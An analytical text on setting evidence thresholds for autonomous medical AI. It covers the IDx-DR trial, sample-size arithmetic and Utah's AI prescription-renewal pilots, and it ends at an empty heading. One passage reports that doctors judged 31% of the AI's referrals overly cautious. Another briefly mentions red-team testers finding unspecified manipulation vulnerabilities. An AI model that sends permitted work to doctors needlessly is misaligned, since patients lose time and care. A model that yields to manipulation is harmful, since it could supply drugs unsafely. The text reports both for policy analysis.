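Doctors may lose skills once they stop approving a tool's outputs, so before a regulator lets the company remove the doctors, it should decide how well the tool must perform alone. An evidence threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that a tool must reach before the regulator may widen its domain. "The tool must be safe" is too vague to be a threshold, because the company and the regulator could disagree about whether the same results meet it.

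### The parts of a threshold

Suppose the dosing company wants its tool to send doses straight to the pharmacy. It runs a study of 10,000 new patients, in which the tool sets the dose for half and doctors set it for the rest. The regulator might require 95% confidence that the tool's share of unsafe doses is at most one percentage point higher than the doctors', both overall and among patients over 80.

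The measure is what the study counts, here unsafe doses. The choice of measure matters because the tool could match doctors' doses closely on average and still propose a few dangerous ones. The comparator is what the company tests the tool against, here doctors working without it. The margin is how much worse than the comparator the tool may be and still pass, and the confidence level limits the chance that a tool that exceeds this margin passes by luck.

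Subgroup requirements can determine the size of the whole study. Suppose the tool and the doctors both choose an unsafe dose 2% of the time. With 5,000 patients in each half of the study, the tool would almost always pass overall. But if only 1,000 patients in each half were over 80, it would fail in that group about half the time, even though it was as safe as the doctors. The company would have to recruit more patients over 80 or persuade the regulator to accept a wider margin for them.

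The last part is a deadline for the company and regulator to set all the others. Without it, the company could see its results first and then choose a margin that its tool had met.

### IDx-DR's targets and results

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

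*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind this decision. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software before the study and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. Expert photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

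The analysis covered 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.2% in the main statistical analysis. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Partway through the trial, the sites began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases of disease, and the specificity after correcting for this was 90.7%. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

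The trial did not establish that true sensitivity was above the 85% target, because the confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Its statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity "performance thresholds" and attributes them partly to regulatory requirements and partly to the number of patients the company expected to enrol. Expected enrolment is a poor reason for choosing a target, because it is unrelated to the harm a missed case does.

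Another 73 people completed the trial but had no usable result. The Wisconsin readers had not completed a grading for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still enough to pass the test. The software could not grade the other 33, ten of whom had more than mild disease. Under FDA's labelling, clinics are to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so the ten count as missed only if a clinic does neither.

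Most of the disease the software missed was not immediately dangerous. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A single sensitivity figure does not show this, because it counts a missed moderate case the same as a missed sight-threatening one.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in clinics, partly because novices took the photographs and partly because the Wisconsin readers had better images than the software did. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss three cases in 100, rather than the 13 in 100 it missed in clinics.

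FDA kept the indication close to what the trial had tested. It covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it allows only one model of camera. FDA also warned that the software does not look for other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them, though an eye specialist might have noticed the sign.

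Later trials used different thresholds. AEYE-DS, a competing system for the same condition, had targets of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. It scored about 93% and 91%. Its targets allowed more missed cases but fewer false alarms than IDx-DR's. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* found no universally accepted threshold for such software.

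The maker of IDx-DR ran a new trial for a version that works with a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial as preregistered, but enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and the company didn't register its endpoints until 29 March. FDA had advised on the endpoints, so the company may well have fixed them before enrolment, but the registration date alone can't prove that it did.

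### IDx-DR outside its indication

A German hospital used IDx-DR much more broadly than the US indication allows. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 inpatients aged 8 to 92, half of whom had type 1 diabetes. The staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils and could not retake photographs that the software rejected. Only 63% of patients got a result, compared with about 96% in the US trial, where almost a quarter of participants needed drops. Patients without a result were much older on average, so the system failed more often in a group at higher risk of other eye disease.

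The software rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did for 41.0% of patients with a result, and as less severe for 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overrating severity an error that does not endanger the patient. That is mostly true for the person tested, but unnecessary referrals use up appointments that other patients need.

Performance also depended on who operated the camera. For one medical student, the share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. A threshold for a system like this should therefore specify the operators' training as well as the software version.

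FDA's 2018 decision did not authorise this use, so these results don't show that the decision was wrong. As with the insulin pumps, a wider indication would have needed tests in the new patients.

### How many error-free cases rule out a rare harm

A screening test can miss 13% of cases and still be useful, partly because patients can take it again the next year. If an error can kill, the acceptable error rate may be one in many thousands, and a study may find no errors at all. The company then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

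If each case independently has the same probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

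After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,000 as high as 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 such cases. The same arithmetic applies to any stage that ends after a set number of reviewed cases, as in Utah's pilot.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim. Requiring a perfect record would also reject many good systems. A tool with a true error rate of one in 20,000 has half the allowed rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. A company confident in its tool would do better to plan a larger study that allows a few errors.

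The rule applies only if the cases are independent, and medical cases often aren't. If every clinic in the study uses laboratories that report kidney results in the same units, 30,000 cases provide no evidence about what happens when a laboratory uses different ones. If the correlation between errors in the same clinic is only 0.01, then 1,000 cases from each of 30 clinics provide about as much information as 2,700 independent cases. The upper bound then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900.

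It also assumes that someone would notice an error. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, and some in the experiments on automation bias caught half or fewer, the company needs twice as many cases to support the same claim.

### Why a grave harm needs a stricter threshold

Expected harm over a year is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error and the number of outputs. Suppose the dosing tool makes 100,000 proposals a year and can make two kinds of error. It might propose a dose one step too low, and the patient would lose the equivalent of one day of good health before the dose is corrected at the next visit. Or it might raise the dose of a patient whose blood test shows dangerously high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse. If one in 50 of those patients dies and loses ten years of life, the average loss is 73 days per error.

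After 1,000 cases with neither error, each could still occur in up to 0.3% of proposals, or 300 times in the 100,000 proposals made each year. At that rate, doses that are too low would cause the loss of 300 days of good health a year, which better blood-pressure control could easily outweigh. The potassium error would cause six deaths. The true rates may be much lower than 0.3%, but 1,000 cases are too few to show that.

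To limit the potassium error to the same 300 days a year, the company would have to show a rate below about one in 24,000, which takes 73,000 error-free cases. The FDA applies the same logic when it contrasts antibiotics for strep throat with clot-dissolving drugs for stroke. Evidence strong enough to justify automating the strep decision could be far too weak for the stroke decision, even if the software were equally accurate at both.

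Few companies could check 73,000 cases before launch, but a company can reduce the risk in other ways. The dosing company could add a fixed rule that blocks any increase when potassium is high. It would then have to show that the rule works and that the potassium result reaches the tool correctly, which is much easier than estimating how often a model makes a rare mistake. It could also keep requiring a doctor's approval for patients with kidney disease, who are more likely to have high potassium, and remove that requirement for everyone else.

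More evidence is worth collecting when an AI will serve more patients, because a study costs the same whether the AI goes on to make 2,000 proposals or two million. Reviewing 73,000 cases would be reasonable for a national chain but far too much for one clinic.

### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

Counting errors works best when the inputs are similar and each case has a right answer. People can ask a conversational system almost anything, so no study can cover every question. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested assessing the competence of generative AI devices in much the same way as that of doctors, who qualify without being tested on every possible patient. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, which are standard tests outside clinical care, and would then have to perform well under realistic conditions.

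Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover.

| Group | Element | What a test might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Urgent advice comes neither too late nor too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | The device resists manipulation but still answers legitimate questions |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | It gives no confident answers on disputed or outdated points |
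| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Answers follow current guidelines and account for drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | It asks follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses fit the patient's weight and kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | People with little medical knowledge understand the answer |
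| Generalisability | Consistency | Rewording a question doesn't change the advice |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance holds across accents, dialects and types of patient |
| Agents only | Multi-step tasks | The device stops for a human check before an irreversible action |

A maker would choose the elements that fit its device's use and risk, according to Crowell & Moring. Hall Render explains that the maker would also choose the expert judges and set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Good scores for the underlying model alone would probably not be enough, according to the law firm WSGR, because instructions, safeguards and screen design can all change performance.

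Each safety element needs its own pass mark, so that a high score for communication can't make up for missed heart attacks. If the regulator averaged the scores, a device that scored 98% on nine elements and 40% on recognising emergencies would still get 92%.

Another weakness of published benchmarks is that a model may have seen the questions in training. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) cites an experiment in which the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39.4% after researchers made subtle changes to a well-known programming test. FDA has asked whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, which would help as long as they replaced the questions regularly.

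FDA calls the next step clinical confirmation and describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the dosing tool, they might work as follows:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the company runs the tool on old patient records.
- **Shadow deployment:** the tool proposes doses for current patients, but their doctors never see the proposals.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients who, for example, mention a side effect only when asked.
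- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the tool's doses in real cases, sometimes without knowing who or what chose them.
- **Prospective study:** patients take the doses and researchers follow what happens to them, perhaps in a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment is probably the most practical way to collect tens of thousands of cases without endangering anyone. It also exposes the tool to late laboratory results and incomplete records, which a cleaned set of past records may leave out. But if the tool proposes 20 mg and the doctor prescribes 10 mg, nobody learns what 20 mg would have done. Only a prospective study can show how patients fare on the tool's doses.

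FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That seems right for software that summarises records, because an expert can check the summary against the original. Omitting the study would be harder to justify for a tool that sets doses on its own.

FDA Law Blog considers the five methods reasonable and familiar from other devices. It expects difficulty with sample sizes and statistical analysis, on which FDA has asked for advice. It also points out that FDA doesn't discuss how makers should set their pass marks.

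### A consensus panel or a median clinician

When an answer has no single correct form, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus represents the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A panel decides what the right answer is, while a median clinician sets the level of performance the device must reach, so a company that chooses the median clinician still needs somebody to decide which of that clinician's answers were right.

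Suppose the median doctor chooses the panel's preferred dose in 80% of cases and the tool does so in 85%. A patient whose own doctor scores 90% would still be worse off with the tool. The median is a fair comparator if the tool will replace doctors of all abilities, but a poor one if the first clinics to adopt it have unusually good doctors. FDA also asks whether the tool should be compared with a generalist or a specialist.

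A comparison with doctors can also set a very low bar. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease that experts found using the same grading scale. If FDA had required IDx-DR only to match an ophthalmologist, the target could have been far below 85%.

Doctors disagree with one another, which limits how much an AI's agreement with them can prove. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded images from 335 screening visits. All three agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. They had no special training in grading, and trained readers would probably agree more often, but many companies would readily accept three retina specialists as their reference panel.

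A system's measured performance depends on the grading criteria as well as the graders. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity to disease that needed referral was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another, with the same patients and software. The software would have met an 85% target only under the first set.

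If a panel is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect device will agree with it only 95% of the time, while a device that copies the panel's mistakes will score 100%. Panel errors also make apparent false alarms hard to interpret. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR flagged 332 patients, including 141 of the 142 who needed referral according to a consensus of ophthalmologists. Most of the other 191 were probably false alarms, but some may have had disease that the ophthalmologists missed, and comparing the device only with their consensus can't show which.

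Patient outcomes are a better test where researchers can measure them. The scale that the Wisconsin readers used comes closer to this than ordinary opinion does, because its grades relate to patients' later outcomes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a prognostic standard for this reason. For the dosing tool, researchers could measure blood pressure after three months and count falls and kidney injuries. They would still need expert judgment for harms too rare to appear in the study.

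### What it costs to wait

FDA has also asked whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, which may be a late appointment or none at all. That comparison supports a serious case against high evidence thresholds. A patient who goes blind while waiting for an authorised test is harmed as much as one the test wrongly clears, but only the second patient is likely to appear in a report about the device.

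Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports a share of 30–40% in smaller US health systems and low-income cities. In a randomised trial, Wolf and colleagues tested whether AI could increase examination rates among 164 people aged 8 to 21, who were too young for the system's US indication. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination during a clinic visit. The other group received a referral and extra education, and 18 of the 82 people analysed had an examination within six months.

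Suppose 1,000 people have undiagnosed retinopathy that is more than mild. If half see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. If all 1,000 took a test with 87% sensitivity at their usual clinic, 870 would get one. Even a test with 40% sensitivity would find 400, slightly more than the 365 found now. A regulator that held back the 87% test until its sensitivity reached 95% would leave about 500 more people undiagnosed in the meantime.

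That doesn't make 40% an acceptable threshold. People who already see an ophthalmologist would be much worse off if they switched to the weaker test, and a false all-clear might persuade others to cancel an appointment. A regulator could restrict a less accurate test to patients who would otherwise have no examination, though clinics might not comply. Detection also helps only if patients get follow-up care, and nine of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result did not see an eye specialist within six months.

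Evidence was not the main cause of delay for IDx-DR either. The trial enrolled its patients in seven months, and the FDA decided on the application in three. Fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI-based eye screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. Autonomous screening had no billing code of its own until 2021. A lower evidence threshold could have saved a few months at most, and few patients would have benefited.

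A regulator can compare the harm of delaying a good tool with the harm of authorising a bad one. Suppose a further study of the dosing tool would take a year and settle whether it is safe. During that year, a good tool would prevent 40 strokes and a bad one would cause 200. If *q* is the probability that the tool is good, authorising it now would prevent 40*q* strokes on average and cause 200(1 − *q*). Authorising it now therefore prevents more strokes than it causes if *q* is above about 83%. If *q* is lower, the regulator should wait for the study.

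The break-even point depends on how long a bad tool would stay in use. If monitoring exposed it after three months instead of a year, it would cause 50 strokes instead of 200, and the regulator could authorise the tool at any probability above 56%. FDA is interested in accepting more uncertainty before sale because monitoring could catch a bad tool early. But the 56% threshold applies only if someone notices the extra strokes within three months and has the power to stop the tool's use.

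## Utah's phased pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah let an AI system start renewing prescriptions before the evidence was complete, and planned to collect the rest while gradually reducing doctors' supervision. The state announced the pilot, the first of its kind in the US, in January 2026. At first, doctors at Doctronic, the company that makes the system, check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, they will later check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they will check only a sample.

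### What Utah waived

US law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product. The parties signed the office's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft".

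Under the agreement, Utah does not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription. The state also will not discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep the right to sue. The waiver does not cover Doctronic's other services, and it protects the company only while Doctronic follows the agreement.

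Doctronic argued in its proposal that most renewals are routine and that doctors often approve them without any contact with the patient. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He said about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. The pilot could address only part of that 30%, because the figure includes people who can't afford the drug.

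### What the AI may renew

The patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then compares them with records from Surescripts, a national network that tracks which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. If the software finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

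The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including lisinopril, so the AI could renew a lisinopril prescription, but unlike the dosing tool, it could not adjust the dose. The AI's most likely serious mistake is to continue a drug that a doctor would have stopped or changed.

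The list leaves out controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse), injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI must pass a request to a Doctronic doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Every month, Doctronic has to tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often its doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns about, and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases.

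### The three phases

Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out how the doctors' review shrinks.

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

News reports differed in how they described doctors' review of the prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 in each class of drug. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) also reported 250 for each category, followed by a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare put the 10% sample in phase two.

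The agreement settles both points. Phase one covers 250 patients in total, and phase two includes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Sampling starts in phase three. Axios may have been describing a stricter rule that Doctronic had adopted voluntarily, which the agreement would not prevent.

The stricter rule, which would require 250 reviews in each drug class, would be much better. Doctronic's list has nine classes, so the AI would need 2,250 reviews before it could act alone on all of them. Five of the 192 drugs on the list prevent blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of these drugs, far too few to show that the AI handles them safely.

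### No stated pass mark

In phase one, Doctronic must measure the share of requests that the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how many renewals reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Later phases add the number of patients and pharmacists who ask for a doctor, and then patients' satisfaction. The agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of these measures.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets another condition, that Doctronic demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin. This is too vague to be an evidence threshold. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because 250 cases without a serious error can't rule out a serious-error rate of 1.2%.

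The agreement also allows Doctronic to keep improving the system, including by training it on clinical outcomes. It doesn't require a changed version to repeat an earlier phase. By phase three, the AI might therefore differ a good deal from the version doctors checked on the first 250 patients. The kind of change plan FDA authorises would at least specify a test for each new version.

### The first five months' results

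In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

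The doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to refer a case to a doctor and considered the other 31% overly cautious. About 9% of all requests therefore went to a doctor unnecessarily. This takes patients some extra time, but it is sensible for a new system to err on the side of caution. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned version would need new testing because it would approve cases that the current version leaves to doctors.

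Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, the first doctor would have questioned 16 of them, and five would have remained in dispute after the second review. With a sample that size, the true rate behind the 97% could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

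The company's method also inflated the 97% figure. Only disputed cases got a second review, so the second doctor could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved cases would presumably have produced some objections too. The first doctors' objections also reflected more than random differences of opinion. The second doctors approved only about two-thirds of the disputed cases, when they should have approved about 91% if the objections had been random.

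Doctronic's own doctors did all this reviewing, and the company needs good results to reach phase two. They judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not see what it had failed to ask. Reviewers also tend to accept an AI's recommendation if they see it first, as the mammography experiments showed.

The state's AI office has started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists outside validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. It also reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but doctors can agree and still be wrong if they are missing the same blood test result.

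In the week of the January announcement, a state spokesperson cited an agreement rate of more than 99%, according to Axios. That figure probably comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that Doctronic included in its proposal, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study. It was weak evidence for the pilot because urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

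As a rough estimate, if each of the 1,000 patients in phase two made one request and the May rates held, the AI would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies. The first reviewer would want more information on about 65 of them, and the second reviewer would also object to about 22 of those 65. Some of these patients would already have collected their pills by the time the reviewers objected.

### Safety reports and adversarial testing

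Most of those disputed renewals would probably do little harm. About three months after launch, the AI office reported on its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received two monthly reports from Doctronic and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where a doctor disagreed with the AI, and no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate". But since a doctor had approved every renewal, these reports couldn't show what would happen without a doctor's approval.

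The office had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had put off measuring most benefits until later phases. It had heard informally that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages.

Outside testers had also tried to manipulate the system (red teaming) and found potential vulnerabilities, which the office describes only in general terms. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks stop the AI from supplying controlled substances.

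That conclusion is plausible, since few people would deceive a chatbot to get more blood-pressure pills. Accidental omissions are probably a bigger danger, and testers who attack the system won't necessarily find them. At the medical board's May meeting, its chair, Alan Smith, warned that the AI's answers can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out parts of their history without meaning to.

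### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned about the pilot only after it had started. Nobody had told the board about the pilot agreement, even though the board was due to receive the pilot's benchmark results under it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

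The state refused the next day. Officials replied that doctors were approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data. They also objected that the members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board answered that objection on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter in open session, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

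The state's reply was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's main concern, renewal without a doctor. The board, however, compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal. Many real renewals get much less attention than that, as Doctronic had argued and the AI office later agreed.

Other groups shared the board's concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspending the pilot and warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

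Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, gave a more mixed assessment in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's mistakes injure patients. She also warned of scope creep, in which a company substantially changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. That warning is hard to dismiss because no test is required for new versions. State slides now list Mello as a member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI.

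### Should the AI see the patient's medical record?

Critics also objected that the AI did not have access to patients' full medical records. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the patient's latest kidney test or a doctor's note about stopping a drug. If a woman taking lisinopril became pregnant, her clinic's record might show the pregnancy, but the AI would have to learn about it from her.

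In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. Under the strictest, the AI could renew a prescription only if it had obtained the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free video visit with a clinician. Under the second, Doctronic would recommend these steps and record the reason if the patient declined. The third was to change nothing.

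The office chose the second option. It pointed out that emergency doctors and telehealth companies often prescribe without full records, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. It also worried about access, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may have no record to retrieve.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because under the strictest option a patient without a record could still take the free video visit. The AI would have to turn away only people who would neither provide a record nor take the visit. The comparison with emergency care is also limited, as the office acknowledged. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and records matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot covers.

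The office also based its choice on doctors reviewing every renewal before it goes out in phase one. In phase two, they would review renewals only after they go out, so the office should reconsider the choice before that phase begins.

The memorandum proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing a common blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The patient would also need recent laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

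These rules contradict the memorandum's defense of the drug list, which is that it excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The office also proposed a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and recommended removing one heart drug from the list.

The memorandum partly addressed Mello's point about liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

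### Where the pilot stands

In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after launch. Reaching 250 patients by then required only slightly more than one new patient a day, so either few people were using the service or the state was holding it back. Pavelle described repeat use as "off the charts", but repeat customers don't count towards the 250.

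The agreement's 12-month term began at signing and was due to end on about 24 October 2026. More than two months had passed before the public launch, which left less than ten months for all three phases. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year if it applied at least 30 days before the term ended. It is unclear whether Utah granted an extension or whether phase two has begun.

### Later pilots

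Utah signed a second agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. It lets the company Legion Health use AI to renew psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them. The AI can't diagnose, change a dose or switch drugs, and it can't renew controlled substances or antipsychotics. If it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, it must immediately send the patient to a human clinician.

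Legion's agreement sets pass marks, while Doctronic's does not. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the pharmacy gets the prescription. They must agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review after the pharmacy gets it. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass that stage only about one time in eight.

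Doctronic's 91% would fail Legion's first test, and so would its 97% after a second review. The comparison may be unfair to Doctronic, whose list covers a much wider range of illnesses. Legion's pass marks are also open to doubt, because even an excellent system might never reach 98% if independent doctors agree with each other only about as often as Doctronic's reviewers agree with its AI. Legion could reach 98% safely by sending more of the difficult cases to doctors, but it could also get there unsafely by using reviewers who rarely object. A limit on serious errors, judged by doctors whom the company doesn't employ, would be harder to meet by unsafe means.

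Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October 2026 the companies Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### Did Utah widen the scope too early?

Utah widened its use of AI prescribing by approving the Legion pilot about two months before it published any results from Doctronic. The new drugs were a small change, since Doctronic's list already included antidepressants such as sertraline. The larger change was the addition of a second company with a different system, and regulators could have learned little about that system from Doctronic's results anyway.

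The early approval probably added little risk for patients, because Legion's AI also begins with a doctor approving every renewal. The bigger problem may be the added burden on oversight. According to ABC News, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the refill pilot. Each new company sends monthly reports that somebody has to read critically, and the state had to bring in outsiders to check even the first company's data.

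Utah did not widen Doctronic's permission in the first seven months. The state shortened Doctronic's drug list, proposed stricter checks and kept doctors in charge of every renewal, although the company wanted to move faster. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

The more important decision is when to let the AI act before a doctor has reviewed the case. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the benchmark results that triggered it, and to compare how often the AI disagrees with doctors to how often doctors disagree with each other. Outsiders could then see what result the state had accepted, but only after the AI had started renewing prescriptions on its own.

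## Monitoring after each widening

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's doctors would check only 5–10% of renewals, after the pharmacy had received them. These checks would be the main way to discover that the AI had started making more mistakes. Whether the checks work depends on how many cases the doctors review and whether they can still recognise a mistake after the patient has taken the pills.

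### What can change after authorisation

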